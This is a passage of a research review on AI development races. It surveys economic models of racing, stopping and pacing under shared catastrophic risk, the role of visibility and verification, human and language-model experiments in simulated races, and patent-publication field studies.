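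*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* keeps safety effort fixed and lets companies choose only how much computing power to use to make their models more capable. Danger still rises with speed, because faster companies have less time to learn about safety before they reach the most dangerous systems. Its main scenario assumes that a race between three companies produces the AI Futures Project's 18-month takeoff, with its 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. In this scenario, a common rule that served the companies' joint interests would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 4 per cent.

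In this model, each company races harder as more join if the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each company adds its own source of danger, each may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the scenarios examined.

If every company immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, the pressure to race could disappear, because all would work from the same technology and none could get ahead. Each would then bear all of the added danger from its own research, instead of only part of it, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real publication would have a weaker effect because it comes late and leaves much out. Seeing a rival's test scores would have no such effect, because it would not remove the lead.

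The numbers depend on an assumption about how strongly companies want to win. Li Gan, the economist who built the model, set that strength so that racing companies would put half their computing power into research. The desire to win therefore accounts for whatever haste the model's other motives don't explain.

### When a disaster harms everyone equally

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argued that even the risk of a terrible disaster may not stop competitors from rushing if the disaster would harm careful and careless competitors alike.

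Two states can each deploy AGI. Its value is V, deployment costs I, and it is safe with probability π. If it isn't, both states lose D. If it is safe, the state that moves second receives a share S of the value. The payoffs are

first mover: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second mover: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state moves first or second, so it cancels when the state compares the two. Moving first is better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

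Suppose AGI has an even chance of being safe, deployment costs 10 and the second mover gets nothing.

| Loss to each state from a disaster | Value of AGI at which states rush to deploy | Value at which the first mover breaks even | Value at which the two states together break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 120 | 220 |
| 200 | 20 | 220 | 420 |

If AGI is worth 50 and each state loses 100 in a disaster, the first mover can expect to lose 35. It deploys anyway because the second mover can expect to lose 50. Tan calls the range between the second and third columns the "suicide region", which widens as the possible disaster gets worse.

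This result assumes that the rival would deploy immediately, and no more safely, if the first state held back. If holding back meant that nobody deployed for another year, and AGI became safer in that time, the loss from a disaster would no longer cancel out and would be a reason to wait. Tan acknowledges that this assumption is important and contrasts the model with a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states decide whether to race in the first place and a large enough disaster can make restraint stable.

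The prospect of a worse disaster can make a state move faster if it trusts its own AGI more than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its own AGI would have a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's a 50 per cent chance. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100, moving first reduces its expected loss by 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment. It would therefore move first even if AGI had no other value. A visible accident that made both states more afraid could make this state hurry.

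Sharing the prize discourages rushing more reliably. In the example with a loss of 100, the states rush once the prize is worth 20 if the second mover gets nothing, 40 if it gets a quarter and 220 if it gets about 45 per cent. Several AI companies already earn money from similar products, which weakens the case for treating the present market as a winner-takes-all race. That assumption is more plausible if AGI would give its owner lasting power over everyone else.

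Tan expects visibility to improve safety early in a race and reduce it near the end. A leader that can verify that its rival is years from deployment can take the time to test its system properly. Near the end, a laggard that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing. This fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding about decisive races, and they interpret the missile and satellite races of the 1950s similarly. But Tan's equations don't include what competitors can see, so Tan's prediction is an informal argument rather than a result of the model.

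### Fixed capabilities and a fixed number of competitors

None of these models directly compares gradual progress with a sudden jump. In the models of Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al., each competitor receives a capability once and chooses a level of safety once, and then the race ends. A higher μ means that competitors differ more in ability, not that they make larger advances. In the model of Stafford et al., knowledge grows in steps, but neither state can speed them up by working harder.

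The number of competitors is also fixed in advance. The calculations above for extra teams show what would happen if more teams entered, but not whether visible progress would cause them to enter. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest a model in which states decide how much to spend and may choose to stay out, as most states have done with nuclear weapons.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model firms choosing when to deploy AI, and find that competition can lead them to deploy too early or too late. Firms may deploy too early when moving first brings an advantage, and this is more likely if their technologies are similar. But they may also wait too long, because they can learn about the dangers from a rival that deploys first.

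## Whether seeing rivals helps them slow down together

In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause in AI development if all their competitors paused too. A company with that preference needs to know what its rivals are doing, and the strongest theoretical case for visibility rests on this need. In Fudenberg and Koh's two models, competitors can react to each other during the race, so a firm that slows down may lead its rival to slow down too.

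### A stop that the rival can see

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that improve their technology at the same fixed speed until each chooses to stop. A firm that has stopped cannot start again. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. A disaster can end both firms' profits for good, but only while at least one firm is still advancing. The risk at any moment depends on how advanced the leading firm is.

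A firm gains from continuing alone as long as progress would raise its profit at a faster rate than the hazard rate. The *ceiling* is the level of progress at which this gain runs out for firms that are tied. Beyond it, a firm would rather stop even if its rival had stopped at the same level.

Suppose both firms reach the ceiling and one of them stops. The other sees this immediately and could pull ahead unopposed, but even an unopposed lead is no longer worth the danger, so it stops too. The first firm can predict this, so it knows that stopping will end the danger and keep it level with its rival. It could do no better by continuing. Neither firm therefore goes past the ceiling in any equilibrium. Tan found that the size of a shared disaster doesn't deter states from rushing, but in that model the rival deploys regardless of what the first state does, whereas here the rival stops when the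 first firm stops at the ceiling.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples is a contest for market share. If the firms' technology levels are x₁ and x₂, the first firm's profit is proportional to

e^(0.3x₁) × e^(x₁) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂)).

The first factor is the value of a better product, and the rest is the firm's market share. The hazard rate is 0.2e^(0.4t) when the leader's level is t.

When the firms are level, progress raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.8, of which 0.3 comes from the better product and 0.5 from customers it takes from its rival. The hazard rate reaches 0.8 when t = 2.5 × ln(0.8/0.2) = 2.5 × ln 4 ≈ 3.47, so this is the upper limit on t.

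A firm whose rival never got started has fewer customers left to win. Its gain from progress is 0.3 + 1/(eᵗ + 1), which falls to the hazard rate at about t = 1.91. The leading firm does not stop before this point in any equilibrium. The two firms together would do best to stop at about t = 1.01, where the hazard rate reaches 0.3, because one firm takes customers at the other's expense.

| Stopping point | Technology level | Hazard rate on arrival | Chance of disaster on the way |
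|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the two firms jointly | 1.01 | 0.30 | 22% |
| Best for a firm whose rival never started | 1.91 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Ceiling with instant visibility | 3.47 | 0.80 | 78% |

Instant visibility thus prevents an endless race but still allows a very dangerous one. In one equilibrium of this example, both firms reach the ceiling.

The ceiling also depends on the danger ending when the firms stop. If the danger instead stays at the level they have reached, stopping only prevents a further increase. Under Fudenberg and Koh's rule for this case, the benefit of stopping in the example never exceeds 0.4, while the gain from continuing is 0.8, so there is no ceiling. The argument for the ceiling also fails if firms can restart. The threat of restarting could then keep a race going or enforce an earlier stop.

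### When the news is slow

A firm that stops before its rival finds out keeps losing customers to that rival, and the danger continues. If this could last long enough, the firm would rather keep racing.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with two firms at a point where both would prefer to stop. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5 a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25 a year. The hazard rate is 1 a year and the discount rate is 10 per cent a year. If both firms stop now, each can expect the equivalent of 10 years of current profit. If both race until disaster, each can expect 1.18 years. A firm that stops first can expect 4.7 years if its rival takes an average of one year to find out, but less than 1.18 if the average is more than 15 years. With delays that long, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops.

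The 15-year limit is longer than any real company would take to notice that its rival had stopped. It is this long because disaster is so close in this example that a firm gives up little by stopping. The same formula gives a limit of two years if the hazard rate is 0.55 and the discount rate is 30 per cent.

Faster news rules out endless racing, but each firm still wants the other to stop first, because the firm that stops second ends up slightly ahead. Both may therefore keep racing for a while past the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under some technical conditions and with fast enough detection, the average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection delay.

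### When firms distrust each other

So far, each firm has been sure that its rival would respond rationally. Fudenberg and Koh next add a chance that a firm is the type that never stops, whatever the danger. Trust is then the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

In the same example, suppose trust (the probability that a rival is rational) is only 1 in 12, and rational firms plan to stop together today. One of them could instead keep going until it hears that its rival has stopped. If that news takes three years to arrive on average, the firm loses 5.4 years of profit by waiting when its rival is rational, because the danger lasts longer. It gains 0.44 years of profit when its rival is the kind that never stops. Weighted by these probabilities, the expected loss is 0.45 years of profit and the expected gain is 0.40, so the firm stops as planned.

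If news takes only one year, the firm loses 3.1 by waiting when its rival is rational, or 0.26 on average. The gain of 0.40 from waiting is now larger, so the firm waits. Its rival reasons the same way, and neither stops. Better visibility makes the plan fail because each firm loses less by checking on the other before stopping.

Even faster news helps again, because a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow soon. With a six-month delay, stopping first yields 1.20 years of profit on average, slightly more than the 1.18 from racing.

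| Average time to learn of a rival's stop | What can happen when trust is 1 in 12 |
|---|---|
| 3 years | Rational firms may stop together at once, or race forever |
| 1 year | Firms race forever in every equilibrium |
| 6 months | Two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most 89% |
| 1 month | Two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most 37% |

Stopping is possible at such low levels of trust only because disaster is so close. In this example, if trust is below about 5 per cent, even instant news cannot prevent endless racing. So monitoring can make up for some distrust, but a modest improvement in monitoring may do harm.

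### Keeping pace with safety research

Firms can also slow down without stopping. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose any speed up to a maximum and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of that maximum. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, so a pause doesn't remove the danger until safety research catches up.

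In the *racing* outcome, both firms always go at full speed. In the *pacing* outcome, they advance together at the speed of safety research. If one firm is ahead when pacing begins, it slows down or pauses while the other catches up, unless it is so far ahead of its rival or of safety research that it prefers to keep racing.

Suppose g is one-half and the discount rate is 20 per cent a year. A year of full-speed progress by one firm multiplies its profit by 2.7 and divides its rival's by 2.5. If both firms switch from pacing to racing, each firm's profit grows only 5 percentage points a year faster, because its rival's progress offsets most of its gain. If only one switches, its profit grows 50 points faster.

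If the hazard rate is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, the boundaries between Fudenberg and Koh's cases are 5 and 50 per cent a year. Below 5 per cent, the firms can't sustain pacing, because both would rather race and accept the danger. Above 50 per cent, constant racing is not an equilibrium, because a firm would slow down for a while even if its rival never did. In between, both pacing and constant racing are possible. At 10 per cent, for example, pacing is worth 6.7 years of current profit to each firm and racing only 5, but a firm that slows down alone may lose ground.

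Pacing lasts in the middle range because each firm expects a race to break out if it cheats. That threat deters cheating only if the rival finds out in time. Companies usually build a model some time before they release it, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between the two. A firm that cheats by going at full speed (1) instead of speed g builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond. With a one-year lag and g at one-half, that lead is half a year of full-speed progress. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap.

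Their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive in the example.

| Hazard rate when capability is ahead of safety | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 6% a year | 1.7 months |
| 10% a year | 8 months |
| 20% a year | 23 months |
| 50% a year or more | Pacing survives any lag |

The less dangerous the technology, the more visible internal progress has to be for firms to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their internal work. But racing remains an equilibrium at every lag in this version of the model, so visibility makes pacing possible without guaranteeing it. The model also assumes a hidden system is harmless until its release, so it leaves out accidents inside a laboratory.

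### How much of the haste comes from rivalry

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives a rough idea of how much companies could gain by slowing down together. It separates two reasons why three competing companies go faster than they would under a common rule. One is that arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning the market. The other is that each company takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed adds, because the rest falls on its rivals.

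In the main scenario of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a racing company accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least about 8.3 percentage points. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 points, danger the company doesn't count for 0.5, and competition with rivals for 7.5. When all companies are under a common rule, only the 0.25 points from impatience remain.

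| What drives the companies | Computing power spent on making AI more capable | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and uncounted danger | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Uncounted danger only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap between a 75 per cent and a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe. If companies already count all the danger they cause, removing the contest closes only the last 39 per cent. The contest and companies' failure to count all the danger strengthen each other, and the average of the two figures is 65 per cent. That average falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75. The 91 per cent barely changes if racing companies spend a quarter or three-quarters of their computing power on research instead of half.

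The companies in this model choose one level of research for the whole period and can't respond to each other's progress, so the model doesn't test the effect of transparency. But it shows why a company might want proof that its rivals are slowing down too. If one company alone adopts the common rule's level of research, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, and this drop is about a quarter of what a rule binding all three would achieve.

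### More companies to watch

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models include only companies already in the race, so they can't show whether visible progress that reassures a rival also attracts newcomers.

Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning suggests that newcomers would make it harder for firms to slow down together. They note that their argument for the ceiling extends to more than two firms. If five firms share the market in the earlier example, each has four-fifths of the customers left to win instead of half. The ceiling rises from 3.47 to 4.26, and the chance of disaster on the way there rises from 78 to 89 per cent. Firms would also find it harder to trust that all their rivals are rational. If each rival has a 90 per cent chance of being rational, a firm with four rivals has only a 66 per cent chance that all of them are.

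In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racing companies, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. These figures compare industries of different sizes, and no company in the model decides whether to join.

Additional competitors are not harmful in every model. In *Competitively Irresponsible*, Polborn (2025) found that the main danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that further ones reduce recklessness. In a later model he built with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the effect of entry depends partly on who enters. More firms make the race riskier, but a cautious public project can still improve matters in some circumstances. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, such a project would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to take more care.

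Choi and colleagues' model comes closest to combining entry with a shared danger. But entry in their model means deploying AI, rather than starting a research programme because a rival has reached a milestone. An organisation that waits to deploy may still be building its own system.

### Informing rivals without informing everyone

A firm in *Racing to Ruin* needs to know only whether its rival has stopped, while a firm that is pacing needs to know whether its rival has exceeded the agreed speed. Neither firm has to see its rival's test scores or methods, so companies might be able to reassure each other without revealing what their systems can do.

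Seeing rivals would help companies slow down together only when each company's choice depends on the other's. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race to superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause to make it safe. Suppose the states are equally capable, losing is worth nothing, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. By the paper's formulas, each state races even against a paused rival if it considers a catastrophe less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races. Between those values, each wants to pause only if the other does, so reliable proof of a pause could change what both do.

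Roussel and colleagues also expect a pause to be easier to sustain when states are less sure who is ahead. This is a conjecture based on the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. If it is right, rivals may do best to let each other see that they are holding back, but not how capable their AI is.

An independent verifier could in principle separate the two. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says a verifier might confirm, among other things, the size and speed of a company's computing resources, the results of capability tests and whether the company has applied particular safety measures. The verifier could see all of this but tell rivals only that the company was within the agreed limit. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) explains that the political feasibility of agreements between governments can depend on whether each can tell if the others are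 complying.

The timing of reports would also matter. When trust is low, each firm may wait for proof that the other has stopped, as in the example with a one-year delay. A verifier might avoid this by not announcing that either firm has stopped until both have, so that neither could gain by waiting for the news.

Keeping the details confidential would be difficult. Inspectors could leak them, and rivals might not trust an assurance without details from a verifier they didn't choose. Unlike Ding's confidential warnings, which are for defenders and have to be kept from rivals, these reports have to reach rivals but stay hidden from possible entrants, who may have the same employees or investors as those rivals. An agreement to slow down is also hard to hide, and outsiders would infer from it that the leading companies think they are close to something powerful.

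Even perfect confidentiality would not deter an outsider that already believed AGI was achievable. Pacing could make entry more attractive to it, because leaders that move only as fast as safety research are easier to catch. The companies would then have to bring the newcomer into the agreement or decide how much of their lead they were willing to lose.

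## Experiments with people in simulated races

Competitors in the models work out how their rivals will respond and then do whatever benefits them most. Real people may instead copy a rival out of spite, or keep going when they have little chance of winning. Researchers test this by paying volunteers to compete in simple games.

### A race between two companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran the experiment closest to an AI race, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online, paired them and asked each to play a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both participants chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point,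 and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe company earned 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6.

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. When the race ended, the company that had gone furthest won 100 points, or the two companies shared them if they were level. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

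The equilibria in the table assume that each participant follows one of four rules: always play Safe, always play Unsafe, start with Safe and then copy the rival's last choice, or start with Unsafe and then copy the rival's last choice.

| Maximum risk | Expected points each if both always play Safe | Expected points each if both always play Unsafe | Unsafe choices in equilibrium | Unsafe choices by participants |
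|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 100% | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 100% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 0% | 56% |

When the maximum setback risk is 60 per cent, two companies that always played Safe would each earn more than twice as much as two that always played Unsafe. But a participant whose rival always plays Safe can win the whole prize by playing Unsafe once. In a nine-round race, that choice carries a setback risk of less than 7 per cent.

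The equilibrium changes when the maximum risk reaches 90 per cent because winning becomes too dangerous. Someone who starts with Safe and then copies an Unsafe rival finishes half a step behind and keeps about 17 points. Choosing Unsafe from the start, as the rival does, earns 27 points on average when the maximum risk is 60 per cent, but only 7 when it is 90 per cent. The participants, however, chose Unsafe a little over half the time at both levels.

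### What went with unsafe choices

The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs, and the 2,888 choices they made from the second round on. Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before collecting any data, which helps stop researchers from presenting chance patterns as confirmed theories. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and expected each person's attitude to risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict how often that person chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction.

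They added the 10 per cent group later, and its members did choose Unsafe more often. However, 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. When they adjusted for nationality and other personal characteristics, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

In a further analysis by Fernández Domingos and Han, participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For participants who had themselves just played Safe, the coefficient was 0.607, which means that the odds of an Unsafe choice (the chance of Unsafe divided by the chance of Safe) were about 1.8 times as high. Someone who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would do so about 65 per cent of the time. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which allows each pair its own general tendency towards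 Unsafe, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence that people take more risks when they fall behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both participants had just played Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). A result at least this strong would occur about 5 per cent of the time if position made no difference. When the analysis left out participants' first-round choices, the coefficient was −0.238 and no longer significant. The estimated effect of a lead was also different when participants had just made other choices.

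| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Participant Safe, rival Unsafe | −8% |
| Participant Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

So leaders seemed to relax only if they had just played Safe. One reason may be that people could take the lead only by playing Unsafe more often than their rival, so the leaders included many habitual risk-takers. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their results show associations, not the effect of one choice on the next.

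Patent-race models predict that competitors who fall far behind give up, but in this game they had no reason to. Playing Unsafe cost nothing extra and always earned more in the current round, and only winners bore its risk, so a player with no hope of winning had nothing to lose by choosing it. An AI developer that is far behind, by contrast, has to keep paying for computing power and staff.

### What everyone could see

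Every participant saw the rival's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. No group raced without this information, so the experiment did not test the effect of visibility. It suggests how people respond to what they see, but hiding the rival's position might have made participants more careful or more anxious.

The display also showed how safely the rival was working, which AI companies can seldom see in each other's work. People who had just seen their rival choose Safe were more likely to choose it themselves, much as players in other repeated games return cooperation. This gives some support to the idea that visible restraint helps competitors slow down together. If companies can see only each other's progress, a fast rival may look careless even when it is working safely.

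The stakes were small. The 100-point prize was worth £2, participants could earn a bonus of at most £5, and the session took about 20 minutes. Larger stakes might make people more careful, but they might also make losing harder to accept. A race of about nine rounds also leaves no time for a company to gain a reputation for recklessness or for a regulator to step in. Above all, a setback hurt only the person who took the risk, so the experiment can't show how people behave when their carelessness endangers rivals or the public.

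### Language models in the same game

Fernández Domingos and Han later joined a larger group that had language models play the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with 340 of the human participants over the first five rounds. People chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time on average, while each model's average fell between 17 and 83 per cent.

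Pham and colleagues also measured which facts about the race best predicted each player's next choice. The table gives the strongest predictor's share of the total predictive weight.

| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the companies (44%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last choice (51%) |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Gap between the companies (33%) |
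| People | 56% | Rival's last choice (48%) |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk (40%) |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its rival's last choice carried only 7 per cent of the weight. Claude Opus 5 responded much more strongly to risk than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

Individual models also varied less than people in how they played. When Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play, they found eleven common patterns, and people used all of them. Every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two patterns, and in both, each side began by choosing Safe. A simulation with copies of one model would therefore miss much of the variety in how people compete.

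Small changes to the instructions had large effects. Among the models tested this way, describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very unwilling, raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's own attitudes to risk were almost unrelated to how they played.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this most thoroughly on an eighth, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. So a model can give sensible-looking answers without keeping track of who is ahead.

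Two of the models also raced in larger groups. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three companies, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of companies rose. But the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of companies, so these races don't isolate the effect of adding competitors.

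### Do leaders pull away?

Earlier experiments tested the patent-race models more directly. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) had people play Harris and Vickers's race. Their model predicts that competitors make the most effort when they are level, and that a leader works harder than a laggard. Players who were level did invest more as they neared the finish. But players tended to invest more as they progressed whether they were level, ahead or behind, so closeness to a rival may not have been the reason.

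The gap between competitors mostly did not have the effect the theory predicted. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and leaders did not act as if they had no rival when the gap widened. Zizzo found only limited support for the theory. If AI developers behave similarly, a visible lead may discourage rivals less than the theory predicts.

A newer experiment fits the theory better. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) paired people at random and let them see each other's progress. On average, people put in the most effort when they were level, less when they were ahead and the least when they were behind. Those who started behind were less likely to win. Some of one competitor's knowledge could also spill over to the other. People invested more after a round in which they had gained knowledge this way, which suggests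 that leaked or published methods can spur competitors on as well as save them work.

Laboratory evidence goes against Hinnosaar's prediction that visible effort increases total effort. When three people invested one after another, their total investment fell as more of them could see earlier investments. First players did not make the large opening investments that the theory relies on, and later players responded to large investments by investing heavily too. The first players then learned to invest less. As in the Safe and Unsafe game, people tended to match their rivals, even where the theory predicted they would back down.

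### Moving before a rival does

Rivals can also make people act too soon. In *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2008), 72 students watched the value of an investment rise and fall on a screen. The value tended to rise over time, but the opportunity could vanish at any moment. Each student had a private cost of between 50 and 80 points and could press a key to invest, earning the current value minus that cost. The students played 10 rounds alone, then 25 rounds in groups of three, where only the first to invest earned anything.

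Half the students played a version in which the opportunity usually lasted longer, so waiting was more profitable. Playing alone, they typically invested when the value reached about 87, compared with about 80 in the other version. In groups of three, students typically invested at 66 or 67 in both versions because competition had removed the benefit of waiting, which matches the equilibrium prediction.

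At first the students waited for a profit of about 7 points in one version and 8 in the other, close to the equilibrium for people who always aim for the same profit. But Anderson and colleagues estimated that these targets then fell by 0.11 and 0.21 points a round, which would bring them down to about 4.4 and 2.7 by the last competitive round. After each round, the students learned when their rivals had tried to invest, and this may have encouraged them to move sooner.

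The students also seem to have stayed hasty after the competition ended, when they played another 10 rounds alone. In the version that rewarded patience, they invested at an average value of 79, down from 96 in the first solo rounds, and Anderson and colleagues attribute this drop to the competitive rounds in between. In the other version, the average barely changed. A company used to rushing might likewise keep rushing after its rivals fall away, though a few rounds with students are weak evidence for that.

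The students could not see their rivals invest until each round ended, so the experiment measured the effect of having rivals rather than of watching them invest. The only downside of investing early was some lost profit, because the students had no safety margin to cut.

### Knowing how many others have joined

None of the experiments described above let people decide whether to compete. Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2019), in *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry*, gave 216 students that choice. In each of 40 rounds, each member of a six-person group could take a sure payment or enter a contest for 120 points. Those who entered then chose how much to invest, and each entrant's chance of winning equaled their share of the total investment. The sure payment worked like an entry fee, because entrants gave it up. It was 6 points for some groups and 48 for others.

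Before investing, some groups learned how many people had entered, while others never found out. In theory, this should make no difference to average entry or investment. The table compares the theory with behaviour in the last 15 rounds, when the students had plenty of experience.

| Sure payment | Number of entrants | Entry predicted | Entry observed | Average investment predicted | Average investment observed |
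|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Disclosed | 77% | 57% | 20 | 35 |
| 6 | Hidden | 77% | 48% | 20 | 45 |
| 48 | Disclosed | 23% | 37% | 21 | 46 |
| 48 | Hidden | 23% | 36% | 21 | 29 |

Fewer people entered than the theory predicted when entry was cheap, and more did when it was expensive. Entrants invested more than predicted in every case.

When entry was cheap, disclosing the number of rivals raised entry from 48 to 57 per cent. Investment fell from 45 to 35, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance. When entry was expensive, disclosure had no clear effect on entry but raised average investment by more than half. An entrant who doesn't know the number of rivals has a reason to invest little, because there may be none. Boosey and colleagues suggest that people who learned they had just one or two rivals invested heavily because they enjoyed winning and would have regretted giving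 up 48 points for nothing.

The expensive contest is the closer comparison to AI development, because building advanced AI is expensive and only a few organisations attempt it. It suggests that seeing exactly who else is competing can make competitors spend more, even if it attracts nobody new.

Aycinena and Rentschler, in *Entry in contests with incomplete information*, also found that disclosing the number of entrants can increase entry. In their contests, the prize was worth different amounts to different people, and each person knew only their own value. More people entered when they would learn the number of entrants than when they would not, although the theory again predicted no difference. In both cases, more people entered than the theory predicted.

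In both experiments, people decided whether to enter before they learned how many others had entered, so they were responding to the promise of information about their competitors. They also already knew that someone could win the prize. An organisation that joins the AI race after a rival's breakthrough is responding to the news itself, which is also evidence that the technology is feasible.

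## Field studies of patents, prediction contests and science

Outside the laboratory, rule changes sometimes alter how much competitors can see of each other's work. One of the largest came when the United States began publishing patent applications earlier.

### Earlier publication of patents

Before November 2000, the US patent office kept each application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. Under the American Inventors Protection Act of 1999, the office began publishing new applications after 18 months, as most other countries already did. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate opposing the rule, which they said would harm inventors. Congress adopted it but let applicants opt out if they did not seek patents abroad.

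A patent application has to explain an invention well enough for a specialist to reproduce it, so earlier publication meant that rivals learned sooner that something was possible, who had done it and how. The rule mattered most for major inventions because they took longest to get through the patent office, according to *Forced Out of the Closet*, a study of patents from 1976 to 1996.

Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, estimate that the law brought disclosure forward by about a year and a half. To measure its effects, they compared US patents with their European "twins", which cover the same inventions. The European Patent Office had been publishing applications after 18 months since 1977, so the law changed the timing for only the US twin. A general rise in interest in an invention should have affected both.

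The 2022 version of the paper covers 316,563 US applications filed between 1998 and 2003. Hegde and colleagues report that the law increased the number of later patents citing a US patent by 14.7 per cent over the ten years after disclosure, and that citations began to arrive 25 to 29 per cent sooner.

Rivals could already read about these inventions in the European twins, so the comparison captures only the visibility that American publication added. Hegde and colleagues argue that this added visibility was substantial because inventors mostly follow the patents of their own country's office. In support, they found a larger effect when they used Japanese twins, which few Americans could read. The effect was smallest for applications that an international system already sent to patent offices around the world.

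The overlap between patents is better evidence of what followers did than citations are, because more citations need not mean more racing. After the law, the most similar patents became less alike, while related but more distant patents became more alike. Applicants also abandoned fewer applications. Inventors seem to have stopped repeating rivals' work and built on it instead.

Established companies also spent more on research. The law made the most difference in fields where patents had taken longest to be granted. Listed companies whose patents the law made public about 16 months sooner raised their research spending by 4 per cent. Hegde and colleagues calculate that a tax credit would have to rise by at least 6 percentage points to have the same effect.

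That result concerns companies already doing research, so it is evidence about how hard companies race rather than who joins. Total US patenting, which could include newcomers, rose by about 6.2 per cent, but Hegde and colleagues regard this estimate as only suggestive. It is unclear whether companies spent more because they could see their rivals or because their rivals could see them, since the law made both possible in the same fields. According to Angenendt and Ganglmair, a 2021 study of the law by Kim and Valentine found that both matter, and that the law's effect on a company's innovation depended on whether the company gained more from others' disclosures than it lost through its own.

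How much a patent explains also affects how many people build on it. Some patent examiners are more lenient than others about unclear descriptions, and which examiner an applicant gets is largely luck. *The Effect of Patent Disclosure Quality on Innovation* (Dyer, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) found that patents from lenient examiners had poorer descriptions and led to significantly less follow-on innovation.

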